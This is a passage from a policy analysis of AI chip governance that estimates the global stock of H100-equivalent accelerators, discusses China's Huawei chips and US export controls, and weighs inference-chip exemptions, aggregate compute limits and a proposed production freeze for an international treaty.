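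*4.5 million × (1.26 + 1.58 + 1.99 + 2.50) ≈ 33 million*

That makes about 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, and about 42 million in operation. The estimate is rough, because Epoch AI says most of its intervals span a factor of about two, and its count covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But it implies that the stock grew about 2.8-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reports. GPUs made up 71 percent of shipments in the last quarter of 2025. At that share, they would make up about 37 million of the 53 million sold. Most of the rest are TPUs and Trainium, which can also do both jobs.

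The table shows how long this stock would matter if a split took effect at the start of 2027. It assumes that each chip works for five years, the lower end of Amazon's figure, and that sales either keep growing 2.5-fold a year or stay at their late-2026 level.

| End of year | Old stock still in service, H100-equivalents | Share of all AI computing if sales keep growing | Share if sales stay level |
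|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 53 million | 39% | 54% |
| 2028 | 52 million | 15% | 36% |
| 2029 | 46 million | 5% | 25% |
| 2030 | 33 million | 2% | 15% |
| 2031 | None | 0% | 0% |

If growth continued, the old chips would be a small part of the total after two or three years. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, similarly reports about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and a pace that would bring the number to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

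The old chips' shrinking share helps only if the danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else. It doesn't help a treaty that sets a fixed ceiling, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because one ten-thousandth of the old stock, equal to 5,300 H100s, could reach that ceiling in less than three days. The old chips would remain a serious weakness in such a treaty until 2031, and somewhat longer if owners kept a few working.

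Delaying the split by a year would increase the exempt stock from about 53 million to about 136 million H100-equivalents if sales kept growing. Built-in locks would take years to spread, and the unlocked stock could be very large by then. Registering existing chips at their data centres is possible now. If the five largest owners still hold 71 percent of the stock, an inspector could find most of it by visiting their sites, but about 15 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents would be elsewhere.

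### China's custom chips

Control through TSMC and the HBM makers works poorly for chips that China produces itself. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about one million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI. Later figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by Reuters and cited by Tom's Hardware, put Huawei at about 812,000 chips and nearly 20 percent of the Chinese market. Nvidia still led with 2.2 million cards, but its share had fallen to 55 percent from a claimed 95 percent before sanctions. Alibaba's T-Head came third with 256,000.

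Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power. This can be consistent with the count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards. If all of those cards had been H20s, which have 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, they would have amounted to only 330,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

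It is harder to establish whether US controls hastened this than either side of the trade debate tends to suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that stronger controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity pushed developers toward more efficient models. A correlation within one country can't show what Huawei would have done without the controls, and the Chinese government has also been pushing data centres to buy domestic chips. There is better evidence that the controls shifted demand to Huawei. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead to a pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened controls on the H20. That mechanism is fairly direct, since buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips bought Huawei's instead.

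The controls very likely hastened buyers' switch to Chinese chips while making good ones harder to produce. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its own chips, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US restrictions effectively closed that market. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2.

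Negotiators would be wrong to treat Huawei's Ascend chips as inference hardware because of how they perform today. Chinese chips compete with Nvidia's at inference but don't yet measure up in training, according to Tom's Hardware, though Hugging Face reports that developers have started to train some models on them. Tom's Hardware also cites a study by the bank MUFG that puts the Ascend 910C close to the H100 in computing power, with somewhat less memory bandwidth, so on paper it looks like a training chip. If software or reliability is holding it back, as seems likely, Huawei can improve those without changing the chip itself.

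Inspectors enforcing a treaty would also need to know how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's second analysis, based on the work Chinese companies need to do, estimated 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second analysis's assumption that 20 percent of the chips are busy at any moment. At 10 percent, its estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent, 1.9 million. These estimates are too loose to check a declaration against, so inspectors would need to see records from Chinese factories as well as visit data centres.

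### The objection that inference matters most

Exempting inference chips would be unwise if inference is what makes AI capable and dangerous. IFP and ChinaTalk made a similar argument about the H20. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a related argument against relying on hardware alone, citing more efficient algorithms, better use of inference, and the gains that go to whoever spreads AI through the economy fastest. It recommends combining thresholds on training compute with limits on the type and scale of queries people can run, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

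Hardware measurements support part of this. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research, describes an index of how many AI-agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with a context of 262,000 tokens. The world's total capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its total peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, though its GPU has only about 3.4 times the TPP of an H200. The index estimates potential output, and the GB300 reached about half of its predicted output in a test with the model Kimi K3.

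A regulator who counts only arithmetic can miss much of the growth in what AI systems can do. For example, China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counts these as 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though it considers each H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving models.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that inference uses an already trained model. If people have run that model widely for a year without disaster, more copies of it are probably less worrying than a stronger successor. This argument is reasonable for a single-model chip, which can't load a successor or generate rollouts for one, but weak for programmable inference chips, which can do the work that takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. It fails for both if many copies working together can do what one can't, such as AI research. A cap on the number of single-model chips would reduce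 that risk, and manufacturers could count them at the factory.

### Verifying the work instead of the chip

A government might not need to classify chips if it could limit total computing power or check what a data centre was running. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit on total computing power, at 16 H100s, and attestation could be one way to check what a data centre runs. An aggregate limit would also still work when the market changes, because regulators would need to adjust it as chips became better at inference but wouldn't have to decide whether Ironwood is a training chip.

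Itay Knaan Harpaz, a start-up executive, doubts that such limits are enforceable. In *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), he argues that a data centre, unlike a chip factory, is easy to hide, and that nobody can verify compliance with limits on training runs. He overstates how easy data centres are to hide, since a site with 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal from satellites or the power company. He has a better case that the training itself could be hidden, because a determined state could disguise it as other work, or it could be split among many small sites.

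Chip classes would reduce the work of inspection, because inspectors could skip any chip that can't train. Almost no chips qualify at present, so regulation has to rely almost entirely on aggregate limits and inspection. If the market for single-model chips grows, a separate class for them could reduce that reliance.

### Stopping production

Knaan Harpaz proposes a full halt to making and selling new AI accelerators. Governments would enforce it through agreements with factories and export controls on the machines that print the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company makes these machines. He believes China might agree because it is behind in chips and a mutual freeze would keep the gap from growing.

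His version of a freeze still depends on defining a training chip, because it covers only accelerators "destined for datacenter training clusters". Makers would describe their products as inference chips, and officials would again be relying on declared purpose. To avoid needing a definition, governments would have to stop all leading-edge chips, including the roughly 89 percent of wafers that the four AI designers don't use. Freezing HBM and advanced packaging instead would stop most AI chips and affect everyone else far less, though companies could still build chips that rely on SRAM.

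Even the narrower freeze would be very expensive. Knaan Harpaz expects a severe market correction and probably a recession, with costs in the trillions of dollars, and accepts that scientific computing and medical imaging would also suffer. He thinks the risk from advanced AI justifies this, and that waiting makes a halt harder because more of the economy comes to depend on AI spending. Someone who rates the risk lower would see little reason to accept these losses to avoid having to write a legal definition.

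A freeze would also leave the existing stock in place, as he concedes. One percent of that stock is equivalent to about 530,000 H100s, more than five times the 100,000 that O'Gara and colleagues give as a typical minimum for frontier training. Developers could therefore keep training larger models for some time by moving chips from serving to training. To prevent that, governments would have to restrict how the installed chips are used, which would require the same registration and inspection of data centres as a law without a freeze.
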